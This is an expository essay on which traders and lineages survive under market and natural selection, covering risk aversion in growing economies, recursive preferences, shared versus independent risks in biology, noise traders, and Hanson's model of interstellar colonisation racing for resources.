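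In another example, she is always pessimistic, but less so as time passes, with a forecast that starts out 3.4 percentage points too low. Her weight is 5.8% for a payment in 10 years, which lowers the bond's yield at that horizon by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Her weight rises to 6.7% for a payment in 30 years and approaches 100% for ever more distant payments, but it reaches 50% only for a payment about 2,000 years away. Her consumption shrinks so slowly in this case that she would typically still have about 4% of the total by then.

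## Risk aversion in growing economies and incomplete markets

Risk aversion (γ) has no effect on survival in the last section's theorem partly because total resources are bounded. If output keeps growing, the survival index depends on γ, which at ordinary growth rates can matter as much as patience or accurate beliefs. The outcome can also change if γ no longer determines how readily people postpone spending, if the market has a very large number of traders, or if traders can't make all the bets they want.

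### The growth term

Suppose each trader has a constant γ, so that her marginal utility u′(c) is c^(−γ). If output grows at a rate g and she consumes a share s of it, her marginal utility after t years is proportional to

s^(−γ) × e^(−γgt).

Growth therefore lowers her marginal utility by γg a year even if her share never changes. We can put this expression into the condition that linked A's marginal utility to B's, then take logarithms and divide by t as before. As t grows,

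(γ_B ln s_B − γ_A ln s_A)/t approaches (B's index) − (A's index),

where the index is now

ln β − Σ p ln(p/q) − γg.

No share can exceed 1, so neither logarithm can be positive. If A's index is higher, B's share must go to zero. In a growing economy, a high γ therefore hurts a trader's survival, as impatience and inaccurate beliefs do. In a shrinking economy, g is negative and a high γ helps. When growth varies from year to year, g is the average yearly change in the logarithm of output.

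*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) uses an index with the opposite sign, so the investor with the lowest index survives. In the notation used here, the index is ρ + γg plus a term for inaccurate beliefs.

An example without uncertainty shows how the growth term works. Output grows by 2% a year, and Erin and Frank have the same discount rate ρ, but Erin's γ is 1 and Frank's is 3. Suppose Erin owns nearly everything, so her consumption has to grow at 2% too. By Ramsey's rule, she chooses this growth rate only if the interest rate is ρ + 2%. At that rate, Frank's consumption grows by 2%/3, or 0.67% a year, and his share of the total halves about every 52 years.

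Frank falls behind because he wants steadier consumption over time. He expects to be richer later, so he saves less or borrows to consume more now. If he owned nearly everything instead, the interest rate would have to be ρ + 6% to stop him from doing so. Erin's consumption would then grow by 6% a year, and her share would double about every 17 years. If output shrank by 2% a year, Frank would win, because he would save more for later, when he expects to be poorer.

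To keep up with Erin when output grows by 2%, Frank would need a discount rate four percentage points below hers. Smaller differences in γ also matter. The Treasury's reviewers considered values from 1 to 1.5 plausible for Britain, and at 2% growth the difference between the two ends of that range has the same effect as a one-percentage-point difference in ρ. If growth eventually stopped, the growth term would disappear, but Erin would keep the share she had gained.

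The growth term can also outweigh accurate beliefs. Suppose output grows by 2% a year on average with a volatility of 2%, and an investor with log utility thinks average growth is 2.4%. Her mistake puts her at a disadvantage of 2.0% a year, the same as if she thought a fair coin tossed once a year had a 60% chance of heads. An equally patient investor with accurate beliefs and a γ of 2 would only tie with her, and one with a γ of 3 would vanish. Yan finds that investors with wrong beliefs can't survive if everyone has the same preferences, but even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with wrong beliefs to dominate.

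People may also judge their consumption against a standard of living that rises with the economy. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, adds such habits to Yan's setting. With a habit of strength h, growth lowers marginal utility by (γ − h(γ − 1))g a year instead of γg, so someone with a γ of 3 and an h of 0.5 fares like someone with a γ of 2 and no habit. Among people whose γ is above 1, the one with the strongest habit survives, and among people whose γ is below 1, the one with the weakest does. Muraviev also lets investors learn about growth from a public signal, and finds that someone who wrongly dismisses the signal as noise can outlast someone who trusts it far too much.

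### Separating caution from willingness to wait

Erin and Frank face no risk, yet γ determines which of them wins. Blume and Easley therefore warn that calling γ "risk aversion" is misleading here. As in Ramsey's model, γ measures only how readily people shift consumption over time.

Economists can separate these two traits with recursive (Epstein–Zin) preferences, which use γ for the dislike of gambles and a second number, ψ, for the willingness to shift consumption over time. In the ordinary formula, ψ is always 1/γ. With recursive preferences and no uncertainty, consumption grows at ψ(r − ρ), and the growth term becomes −g/ψ. Frank's dislike of gambles would then do him no harm if he were as willing as Erin to delay consumption.

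Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studies two investors who have the same γ, ψ and ρ but disagree about the economy's average growth rate. They can make any bet, and they never revise their beliefs. Like Dindo, he finds that both may survive, or only the less accurate one may.

To find out who survives, Borovička considers an investor who has lost almost all her wealth, so that her rival's choices determine prices. If her wealth grows faster than her rival's at those prices, her share of total wealth recovers and she survives.

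Suppose the volatility of output is again 2%, both investors have a γ of 5, and the poor investor overestimates growth by 0.4 percentage points. Her rival, who estimates growth correctly, holds the whole market, which yields 0.2 percentage points a year more than a safe loan. She borrows to hold three times her wealth in it. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on Borovička's article, gives formulas for what she gains and loses. The table shows the results for this example, as growth of her wealth relative to her rival's in percentage points a year.

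| Willingness to shift consumption ψ | From the risk premium | From volatility | From saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (equal to 1/γ) | +0.40 | −0.16 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.16 | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| 1 | +0.40 | −0.16 | 0.00 | +0.24 |
| 1.5 | +0.40 | −0.16 | +0.40 | +0.64 |

The optimist's investments do better than her rival's in every row. At these prices, a Kelly investor would hold five times her wealth in the risky asset. The optimist's mistake leads her to hold three times her wealth, which is closer to the Kelly multiple than her rival's multiple of one.

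She also expects a higher return than her rival does. If ψ is above 1, she saves more to take advantage of it. If ψ is below 1, she spends more because she expects to be rich. In the first row, the ordinary case, this extra spending outweighs what she gains from her investments.

If the accurate investor is the poor one, she sells the overpriced asset short. Her wealth then grows 0.40 points a year faster than the optimist's whatever ψ is, so she survives in every row. She takes over when ψ is 0.2 or 0.5, and both investors survive when it is 1 or 1.5.

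### When mistaken investors survive or dominate

A general rule follows from adding each investor's advantage over the other when she is the poor one. QuantEcon's formulas imply that the sum is

(difference in beliefs about growth ÷ volatility)² × (ψ − 1/γ)/γ.

Both investors can survive only if both advantages are positive, which requires ψ > 1/γ. If ψ = 1/γ, the advantages add up to zero, so if one investor would recover from poverty, the other would not. The more accurate investor then wins, as in the ordinary theory. If ψ < 1/γ, both advantages can be negative. Whoever falls far enough behind then keeps falling, so early luck can decide the winner.

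QuantEcon works through the outcomes for an optimist who overestimates growth by half a percentage point, with a ψ of about 1.5:

- **γ below 0.39:** either investor may take over. The poorer one bets so heavily that the volatility of her wealth drags her down further.
- **γ from 0.39 to 1.47:** the accurate investor takes over.
- **γ from 1.47 to 10.7:** both survive.
- **γ above 10.7:** the optimist takes over. Both investors are too cautious to bet much on their disagreement, but the risk premium is large, and she holds more of the risky asset.

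Pessimists have a harder time surviving because they tend to miss out on the risk premium. When γ is 6 or less, an investor who underestimates growth by half a percentage point can survive alongside an accurate one only if ψ is about 2 or more.

The size of the mistake matters too. When ψ is 1, everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth and only their investments differ. Dindo finds that in this case moderate optimism can make up for excessive caution and let the mistaken investor dominate, while stronger optimism leaves both investors in the market. By QuantEcon's formulas, with a γ of 5 and a volatility of 2%, an optimist takes over if she overestimates growth by less than about 0.18 percentage points. Both investors survive if she overestimates it by between 0.18 and 1.6 points, and the accurate one takes over if the mistake is larger. If ψ is greater than 1 + 1/γ, however, even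 an investor who is very wrong survives, because she expects such high returns that she saves enough to make up for her losses.

These outcomes don't depend on the growth rate, because both investors have the same preferences and any growth term is the same for both. In an earlier version of the paper, Borovička (2013) adds that output need not be risky, as long as the investors can bet on an event whose probability they disagree about.

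It is harder to say whether real investors are in the range where both survive. Borovička points out that much asset-pricing research assumes values of γ and ψ in this range. But economists adopted recursive preferences because they help models reproduce market returns, which is only indirect evidence about how people save and bet. The assumption that investors never learn also favours the mistaken one, who would otherwise correct her estimate as more data came in.

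People who dislike not knowing the odds also depart from the ordinary theory. Blume and Easley describe work by Scott Condie on traders who consider a range of probabilities and prepare for the worst of them. If total output is certain, such traders can survive by holding no risk, but they don't affect prices. If output is uncertain and the true odds lie inside their range, they vanish when they compete with a trader who has accurate beliefs and maximises expected utility. They either leave the output risk to that trader, who earns the reward for bearing it, or take on some of it and behave like traders with mistaken beliefs.

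### Risk aversion that rises with wealth

So far, each person's γ has been the same at every level of wealth. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) allows it to change as people grow richer. In its model, two traders in complete markets have the same preferences but different beliefs. The trader with less accurate beliefs vanishes if either total resources or γ stays below some limit, but she may survive if both can rise without limit.

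Inaccurate beliefs affect consumption through marginal utility. Doubling the ratio of two traders' marginal utilities requires a change of about 40% in the ratio of their consumption if relative risk aversion, γ, is 2, but only about 0.35% if γ is 200. If γ rises fast enough, both traders can have similar consumption even as the gap between their marginal utilities keeps growing.

Suppose each extra £1,000 of yearly spending lowers marginal utility by 5%, however rich a person is. Two people toss a fair coin once a year, and one of them thinks heads has a 60% chance. Her mistake increases the ratio of their marginal utilities by 2.0% a year on average, so the gap between their yearly spending widens by about £400 a year and reaches around £200,000 after 500 years. If they each started at £50,000 a year and their total spending grew by 2% a year, each would by then spend about £1 billion a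 year, almost exactly half the total.

Preferences like these are implausible, because a person who spends £1 billion a year would have to dislike a £1,000 coin toss as much as someone who spends £50,000. But Kogan and colleagues show that the hypothesis can fail even for utility functions very close to the constant-γ one, as long as γ varies with consumption. They conclude that economists can't extend the hypothesis much beyond economies in which γ or total resources are bounded.

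### Markets with very many traders

With a limited number of traders, the market eventually singles out the most accurate one. Massari (2014), in *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, considers a market with a continuous range of traders, which approximates one where many people have nearly identical beliefs. If a thousand people's estimates of a coin's bias are a tenth of a percentage point apart, 10,000 tosses are too few to show whose is closest.

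In his main example, total resources are constant, and everyone has the same γ and discount factor. One group consists of "unskilled" traders. Each believes in some fixed chance of heads and never changes her mind, but between them they cover every possible value. The other group consists of "skilled" traders, who start out thinking that every value is equally likely and learn by Bayes' rule. The skilled group's consumption relative to the unskilled group's changes roughly in proportion to

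t^((1 − 1/γ)/2).

Both groups survive if γ is 1. The skilled group takes over if γ is above 1 and vanishes if it is below 1. With a γ of 0.5, the skilled group's relative consumption falls by a factor of ten each time t rises a hundredfold.

The two groups place the same bets in total, so the difference comes from saving. Most unskilled traders think they have found a bargain, which raises or lowers their saving depending on γ, as it did for the rivals of the trader who took her beliefs from prices. This effect eventually fades in a small market, because one trader comes to own nearly everything and prices then match her beliefs, but it persists in a large market because there are always enough traders with slightly different beliefs.

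This can eliminate traders who know the truth. Suppose the coin's bias is chosen at random at the start, with every value equally likely. The skilled traders' beliefs are then exactly right, but they still vanish if γ is below 1, contrary to the market selection hypothesis. The survivors are unskilled traders whose fixed estimates happened to be close to this coin's bias, and nobody could have identified them in advance. Prices still become accurate, as the hypothesis predicts, because only traders whose beliefs fit the tosses can last.

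### Traders who cannot make every bet

In complete markets, an accurate trader can profit directly from someone else's mistake. If the bets needed to do this aren't available, a mistake that makes a trader save more can be an advantage. Blume and Easley give an example with two traders, a realist and an optimist, who can buy only one asset. It doubles their money every period, as the realist expects, but the optimist always expects it to triple her money. Both have a discount factor of about 0.35 and a γ of 0.5.

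With these preferences, each trader saves a fraction of her wealth equal to one eighth of the return she expects. The realist expects a return of 2 and saves 25%, while the optimist expects 3 and saves 37.5%. Both earn the same return on their savings, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the realist's grows by 50% every period. If they start with equal wealth, the realist has 1.7% of their combined wealth after ten periods.

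If the traders could also bet on the return itself, the optimist would lose her advantage. In Blume and Easley's more complicated version, neither trader is completely certain, and the optimist vanishes once such bets are available. The example also depends on γ being below 1. With log utility, both traders would save the same fraction. With a γ of 2, the optimist would save about 18% less than the realist, and her share of wealth would fall.

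A trader with accurate beliefs may also vanish because other people's optimism has pushed up asset prices. The return looks poor to her, so her best plan is to spend more now, and she saves too little to survive. Blume and Easley report that Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found that an accurate and patient trader can vanish in a market with only money and one risky asset. They also found that someone usually vanishes in markets of this kind, but beliefs do not determine who.

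Some people can't trade in a market that is open to others. *Long-run survival in limited stock market participation models with power utilities* (Kwon and Larsen, 2025) models two traders, one who can hold shares and one who can only lend at the going interest rate. Both have accurate beliefs and the same γ, below 1. In earlier versions of the model, where they also had the same discount rate, the excluded trader's share of consumption went to zero.

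To see why, suppose the excluded trader is already so poor that the shareholder's saving determines the interest rate. The shareholder saves as a precaution against swings in dividends, which keeps the rate low. At that rate, the excluded trader's consumption grows more slowly than total output by γσ²/2 a year, where σ is the volatility of dividends. With a γ of 0.5 and a volatility of 10%, the gap is 0.25 percentage points a year, which halves her share of output about every 280 years.

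She can make up for this by being more patient. In the same example, her discount rate has to be at least 0.125 percentage points below the shareholder's. Kwon and Larsen prove that, under some further restrictions, both traders survive if the gap is between 0.125 and 0.25 points. Their proof doesn't cover larger gaps. The shareholder can't vanish within this range because, even if she became very poor, she would still have to carry all the risk in the economy, and the reward for carrying it would rise without limit.

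Kwon and Larsen also show that the excluded trader can survive without being more patient than the shareholder in a model by Rodolfo Prieto, where she has log utility and the shareholder's γ is below 1. But growth then makes it harder for her to survive, because her γ is higher than the shareholder's. If the shareholder's γ is 0.5 and volatility is 10%, their condition for guaranteeing that both survive holds only if expected growth is below 0.25% a year.

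## Independent and shared risks: when selection favours risk neutrality

The traders in the last two sections each had a single fortune, and an unlucky toss reduced all of it. In a lineage, many members can each take their own gamble. If their luck is independent, good and bad luck nearly cancel out and the lineage grows at the average rate, so selection can favour risk neutrality, even though it ruins a single bettor.

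### One coin each, or one coin for everyone

Suppose the members of a large population reproduce asexually, live for one generation and inherit their parent's attitude to risk. Cautious members have 1.9 offspring each on average, whatever happens. Gamblers have 1 or 3, with equal probability.

If every gambler tosses her own coin, about half of them have 1 offspring and half have 3. Their numbers double each generation, and after 45 generations they have increased tenfold relative to the cautious. If one coin toss determines the outcome for all the gamblers, their numbers triple in a good generation and stay the same in a bad one. A good and a bad generation together multiply their numbers by 3, so in the long run they grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, per generation. Relative to the cautious, their numbers halve every seven or eight generations.

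Lewontin and Daniel Cohen showed in 1969 that a risk slows a population's long-run growth if all members share it, but not if each faces the same odds independently. Robson (1996), in *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility*, worked out which risk attitudes selection would therefore favour. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, gives predators as a typical independent risk, since they may catch one animal and miss its neighbour, and a very harsh winter as a typical shared one. He adds that most real risks lie in between.

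Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives a growth rate that covers all these cases:

Σ π_s ln(m_s).

Here π_s is the probability of environment s, such as a mild winter, and m_s is a type's average number of offspring in that environment. If all luck is independent, m_s is the same in every environment and the type with the most offspring on average wins. If all luck is shared, every member of the type has m_s offspring, so selection favours log utility over offspring.

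The table applies the formula to the gamblers. In the middle row, three quarters of them have 3 offspring in a good generation, and a quarter do in a bad one.

| Gamblers' luck | Average offspring, bad generation | Average offspring, good generation | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Partly shared | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.94 |
| Fully shared | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.73 |

In the first two rows, the gamblers beat the cautious, who grow by 1.90. Independence gives less protection in a small population. In the geneticist John Gillespie's approximation, which Okasha reports, a type's fitness is its average number of offspring minus a penalty for variance. The penalty is half the variance if the risk is shared, and the variance divided by the population size if it is independent. In a population of 100, the penalty for an independent risk is therefore a fiftieth of the penalty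 for a shared one.

Risk neutrality about offspring does not imply risk neutrality about food or money. In Okasha's example, an animal chooses between 5 units of food for certain and an equal chance of 1 or 9 units. If its number of offspring equals the square root of its food, the safe option gives 2.24 offspring and the risky one an average of 2, so selection favours the safe option even if the risk is independent. Robson and Samuelson's *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (2019) gives a formula for how much more cautious an individual should be about consumption if everyone shares the risk. The formula implies that sharing the risk raises this animal's coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, from 0.5 to 1.

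### Counting offspring relative to everyone else's

In every row of the table, an individual gambler has an even chance of 1 or 3 offspring. If she cares only about how many offspring she has, the rows are all the same to her, even though the row determines whether her type wins.

In Robson's example, selection favours a choice that looks irrational. In the first gamble, one coin decides whether everyone has 9 offspring or everyone has 1. In the second, each individual tosses her own coin for 8.5 offspring or 1. Anyone who wants more offspring should prefer the first gamble, which has a better prize at the same odds. But a population that takes the first gamble grows by a factor of 3 per generation, the square root of 9, while one that takes the second grows by a factor of 4.75.

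The choice makes sense if individuals care about their offspring relative to the population average. A child born when others have few makes up a larger share of the next generation, so it counts for more. Okasha describes work by John McNamara, Alan Grafen and Philip Curry, which shows that the favoured behaviour maximises the expected value of

own offspring ÷ average offspring in the population.

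In the original example with one shared coin, this rule leads to a population in which 19% gamble. The population then averages 1.73 offspring in a bad generation and 2.11 in a good one. The cautious have 110% of the average number of offspring in bad generations and 90% in good ones, while gamblers have 58% and 142%. Both types average 100% across the two kinds of generation, so nobody would gain by switching. The population grows by a factor of 1.91 per generation, slightly faster than if everyone were cautious.

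This rule identifies the best behaviour for a population that can mix gambling and caution, but not which of two lineages wins if all members of one gamble and all members of the other are cautious. The first gambler in a cautious population can expect 105% of the average number of offspring, but if all her descendants gamble on the shared coin, they will almost surely shrink to a negligible share of the population.

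Okasha doubts that evolution could produce creatures that follow the rule directly, because they would have to keep track of how everyone else was doing. At best, it may produce creatures that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex. If so, he expects their choices to violate expected utility theory in some cases. Rats violate the theory in experiments, in ways broadly similar to people, but he leaves open whether evolution can explain the particular violations economists have found.

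### Populations with a mix of attitudes

One way for 19% of a population to gamble is for each member to gamble with a probability of 19%. Biologists call this bet-hedging. In an example that Robson takes from William Cooper and Robert Kaplan, animals with white fur survive snowy winters and those with dark fur survive clear ones. In the extreme case, all animals of the wrong colour die, so a lineage with only one colour eventually dies out. If each animal's colour is random, half of the lineage survives every winter.

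Theodore Bergstrom gives an example of a less even choice, in which squirrels gather either a large or a small store of nuts. One winter in ten is long, and only squirrels with a large store can survive it. Half of the squirrels that gather a large store die while gathering, compared with a quarter of those that gather a small one. A lineage in which every squirrel gathers a small store dies out in the first long winter. A lineage does best when the proportion of its squirrels that gather a large store is three times the probability of a long winter, or 30%. It then survives at a typical rate of 58% a year, compared with 50% if every squirrel gathers a large store.

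Random choice is hard to reconcile with ordinary preferences, because someone who prefers one option has no reason to toss a coin. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, show that a population can achieve the best mix without random choice if its members differ in risk aversion. Suppose everyone can choose between 1 offspring for certain and a shared gamble that gives 4 or a quarter with equal probability. In the long run, the population doesn't grow if everyone makes the same choice, but it grows by 25% per generation if half of them gamble.

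In the best mix, the boldest person is risk neutral and the most cautious has a γ of 2. The best distribution of γ is complicated, but spreading it evenly between 0 and 2 works almost as well. In the example with 1.9 offspring, people with a γ below about 0.37 would take the gamble. With an even spread, they make up 19% of the population, which is also the best proportion.

Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million choices between a safe option and a shared gamble. A population with log utility grew 2.1% less per generation than the best possible mix. The shortfall was 7.7% if everyone was risk neutral and 7.6% if everyone had a relative risk aversion (γ) of 2, but only 0.14% if γ was spread evenly between 0 and 2.

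This works only if one genotype produces people with different attitudes. If each attitude were inherited unchanged, the lineages would grow separately, and the one with log utility would outgrow the others. The model also allows only one shared gamble in each generation. As evidence, Heller and Nehama cite life insurance data in which about 80% of people have a γ between 0 and 2. Elminejad and colleagues' average for economics also falls in this range, but most of their range for finance lies above it. Both sets of figures measure attitudes to money, so they test the theory only if people treat money as their ancestors treated offspring.

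### Luck that changes within a lifetime

In all these examples, a single chance event determines how many offspring someone has in her lifetime. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, let births and deaths happen continuously while conditions change. They find that selection then favours the same attitude to independent and shared risks, as long as the risks affect birth and death rates.

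Suppose good and bad conditions are equally common, and births exceed deaths by 4% a year in good conditions and equal them in bad ones. If everyone shares conditions, the population grows at 4% half the time, which averages 2% a year. If conditions vary independently between individuals and each newborn gets a fresh draw, half the population is in good conditions at any moment, and the growth rate is again 2%.

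Robson and Samuelson explain that this doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the effect of shared risk depends on whether a gamble averages growth rates or population multiples. A generation that triples grows at a rate of ln 3, and one that stays the same grows at ln 1, or zero. The average of these rates is ln 1.73. Shared risk therefore doesn't slow growth compared with growing steadily at that average rate, but it does compared with doubling every generation, which is the average of the two multiples.

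Whether a risk is independent or shared still matters for disasters that kill part of the population at once. Robatto and Szentes find that people should tolerate less of this risk if it is shared. Robson and Samuelson find that the distinction also matters when children take years to mature. If fertility is zero before a certain age and constant afterwards, shared swings in the fertility rate reduce long-run growth, because newborns can't take immediate advantage of good conditions.

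The effect also depends on the age of those at risk. Robson and Samuelson study conditions that change only rarely and find that shared risk to fertility raises growth if it affects the young but lowers growth if it affects the old. Shared risk to mortality raises growth at either age. They conclude that people should seek shared risks to their income when young and become averse to them later, which could explain why older people move out of stocks.

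Luck can also pass from parent to child. A forager who finds a good technique may teach it to her children, who then do well for the same reason. Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, show that such luck makes a population grow faster than the average birth rate would suggest. In their example, nobody dies, and people have a 10% chance of a birth rate of 5% a year and otherwise have no children, so the average birth rate is 0.5%.

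If newborns inherit their parent's birth rate and each person draws a new one every 100 years on average, Heller and Robson's formula gives growth of 4.1% a year. Lucky families keep multiplying and come to make up most of the population. With a new draw every 10 years, growth falls to 0.85%, and with one every year it is just above 0.5%.

Sharing luck with one's descendants therefore helps a lineage, but sharing it with everyone of the same generation can harm the lineage. Heller and Robson argue that the first effect could explain why people who avoid most risks still like a small chance of a very large prize. Even an unlikely prize can greatly raise a lineage's growth if it lasts for generations.

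### Whether reckless traders can win as a group

Financial economists have argued over whether independent risks could also protect reckless traders. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) studies "noise traders", people who trade on mistaken beliefs or worthless information, who underestimate how much returns vary. These traders take too much risk, but they earn higher average returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion. The paper concludes that noise traders as a group could end up with most of the wealth. The typical noise trader would fall behind, but a lucky few would get rich fast enough to make up for the rest.

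Blume and Easley call this "an instructive misuse of the strong law of large numbers". They illustrate their objection with traders who each bet on their own coin. Suppose every coin has a 60% chance of heads and a correct bet doubles the stake. Informed traders with log utility put 60% of their savings on heads and 40% on tails. Noise traders think heads has an 80% chance, so they put 80% on heads and 20% on tails. Everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth.

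Before spending, an informed trader's wealth grows by 4% a round on average and a noise trader's by 12%. An extremely large group of noise traders would therefore double its wealth relative to the informed group about every nine rounds. But a typical noise trader's wealth falls by about 10% a round relative to a typical informed trader's, because losing 60% after tails outweighs gaining 60% after heads.

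A limited number of noise traders keeps up with the group's expected average wealth only for a while. After 10 rounds, more than half of that average comes from traders who have seen at least nine heads. About one in 22 traders is that lucky, so a group of 1,000 would have about 45 of them. After 50 rounds, more than half of the average comes from traders who have seen at least 43 heads. Only one in 16,000 is that lucky, so a group of 1,000 probably has none. To keep up with the expected average, the number of traders would have to grow by roughly 17% a round.

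The disagreement is therefore about whether to let the number of traders or the length of time grow first. The noise traders win if the number of traders becomes infinite before time passes, but their share goes to zero if the number is fixed and time goes on. Blume and Easley say the second calculation is right because real economies contain no infinities.

They are right about a fixed group of traders, but in the biological example the number of separate bets grows automatically as the gamblers reproduce. A lucky gambler has three offspring, who each toss their own coin. A lucky noise trader gets richer, but her whole fortune depends on the next toss of a single coin. As her fortune grew, she could spread it over more coins or divide it among heirs who bet separately. With enough independent bets, the total fortune would grow at close to the average rate.

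An owner who could do this wouldn't need to be risk neutral about her total wealth to win. With log utility, she would act almost as if she were risk neutral about each small bet, because no single loss would matter much. A trader who treated every small bet as cautiously as if a whole fortune depended on it would lose out.

The noise traders in De Long and colleagues' model also don't affect prices. If they came to own most of the market, they would bid up the risky assets they wanted, which would lower the returns on those assets and give better-informed investors a reason to bet against them. Even when prices adjust, though, a continuous range of stubborn traders can outlast informed ones if γ is below 1, as the last section explained.

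Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, uses a simple example to show how having many traders can make up for their lack of skill. If a coin is tossed t times and each of 2^t traders is certain of a different sequence, one of them must be right. But in a market with a fixed, finite number of types, the chance that an unskilled trader stays lucky forever is zero.

### Average shares and typical shares

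The dispute arises because the average over all possible histories can differ from what happens in a typical history. When the gamblers all share one coin, their expected population doubles every generation, which is faster than the cautious population grows, but in a typical history the gamblers' population grows by a factor of only 1.73 per generation.

The same gap appears in the gamblers' share of the population. If they start with 1%, their average share after ten generations, over all possible sequences of coin tosses, is about 1.5%, but with five good generations and five bad ones it is 0.4%. A few histories with eight or more good generations raise the average. The average share must eventually fall too, because no share can exceed 100%. The gamblers' expected number relative to the cautious has no such limit and keeps growing by 5% a generation, even though they almost surely dwindle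 to a negligible share.

A lineage can bring its typical growth closer to the average by spreading over many places. Suppose a separate coin flip in each place decides the outcome for all the gamblers there, and the gamblers scatter evenly over all the places in every generation. They grow by a factor of 1.73 per generation with one place, 1.86 with two, 1.91 with three and 1.97 with ten, and three places are enough for them to outgrow the cautious.

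Spreading out protects a lineage only if its members keep moving between places. If each local group stays where it is, some can shrink generation after generation through bad luck while others grow. The lineage may grow at nearly the average rate at first, like the large group of noise traders. But if the number of places is fixed, its long-run growth is 1.73, because even the luckiest group eventually grows at about that rate. Spreading out also gives no protection against bad luck that hits every place at once.

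Hanson applied Robson's result to people's fears in a 1997 follow-up message. He expected a large population to have evolved very little aversion to independent risks, but as much aversion to risks correlated across the population as log utility implies. He suggested that this may explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about ecological collapse, war or a plague like AIDS. He gave no measurements of these fears, but a plague or war that kills many people at once is close to the kind of sudden disaster for which Robatto and Szentes still find a difference between shared and independent risk.

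## Expansion: insatiable and satiable values in a race for resources

Spreading out makes a lineage safer from local bad luck, but whether it settles a thousand places or a billion depends on how much it wants. Satiable values are ones that a finite amount of resources can satisfy almost fully, such as a wish for one's descendants to live comfortably on one planet. With insatiable values, such as a wish for as many happy people or as many paper clips as possible, more resources are always better.

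The case for expecting insatiable values to win starts with empty territory, where settlers gain resources they can use to settle more. Both kinds of agent expand at first, because both want more than they have. Once the satiable agent has nearly everything it wants, it stops reinvesting, while the insatiable agent continues. Suppose each starts with one star system and doubles its holdings every century, and the satiable agent stops after ten doublings. After 1,000 years, each has about 1,000 systems. After 2,000 years, the insatiable agent has about a million, and the satiable agent's share of the total has fallen from half to 0.1%. The satiable agent has lost nothing by its own standards, like Ramsey's families who stop saving when they reach bliss.

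Satiability is a matter of degree, and relative risk aversion (γ) is one way to measure it. With γ = 2, an agent values wealth w at −1/w, which rises towards zero but never reaches it. Once its wealth has grown a hundredfold, the agent has 99% of the benefit that unlimited wealth could bring. Log utility has no such ceiling. This is partly why Frank, with a γ of 3, fell behind Erin in a growing economy, though Frank's wealth kept growing. An agent that is 99% satisfied still prefers more wealth to less, so it stops expanding only if expansion has a downside, such as effort, risk or less present enjoyment. If self-replicating probes removed almost all of these downsides, even a nearly satisfied agent might keep expanding.

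*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that extra resources may bring so little benefit that advanced societies have no incentive to settle whole galaxies, which would help explain why we see no sign of aliens. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that this kind of explanation works only if nearly every advanced civilisation holds back, because a single old one that didn't could seed a large region over millions of years. The argument from selection likewise needs only one insatiable agent, however many others are satiable.

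Insatiable agents also differ in what they want resources for. An agent that wants paper clips must at some point stop building ships and start making paper clips, and the resources it uses for them no longer help it expand. An agent that wants growth itself never has to divert resources from expansion.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled how colonists would behave after spreading from star to star for a very long time. Resources are concentrated at "oases", such as stars, with almost nothing in between. A colony grows at an oasis and then launches "seeds", craft that can start new colonies elsewhere. Many seeds fail on the way. The first seed to land keeps the oasis, because nobody enforces property rights in empty oases. Enforcement would be hard against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists choose which oases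 to settle, how long to let a colony grow, how many seeds to launch, how fast and tough the seeds should be, and how far they should fly.

At the frontier, where every oasis ahead is empty, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R/(C × A).

Here R is the resources the colony has for seeds at launch, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. The frontier's speed is the length of a hop divided by the time from one landing to the next.

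Suppose colonies at the frontier multiply fivefold each generation (G = 5). Some colonists could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, or send their seeds a little farther, with more losses. They would multiply more slowly but pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new frontier. Others could then outrun them in the same way. This stops only when G has fallen to 1. An oasis may then launch a vast number of seeds, but on average only one founds a colony.

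Seeds that can survive the journey are therefore extremely valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion gets through, halving the danger at every point along the route raises a seed's chance of surviving to one in a million. A million of these tougher seeds would then produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion plain ones.

Hanson finds that the colonists whom selection leaves at the frontier are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the frontier, but discount returns that fall behind it. Selection also leaves them close to risk neutral about losing any one seed, as it does gamblers who each toss their own coin. Hanson thought risk neutrality less plausible for dangers that threaten a whole region, such as a burst of gamma rays.

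The waste happens behind the frontier, where most of the settled volume eventually lies. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they use up whatever supports rapid growth and leave to chase the frontier instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. They leave unused anything that supports only slow growth, which might include most starlight and the mass of the stars. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. He suggests that such a wave could have passed our part of the universe long ago and missed the solar system, which would explain why the stars around us look untouched.

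The model allows for slower colonists with different preferences, who could follow the first wave and use what it left. Hanson mentions them but does not model them in detail. A second wave that started from the same point and moved at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half as much volume as the first in the same time.

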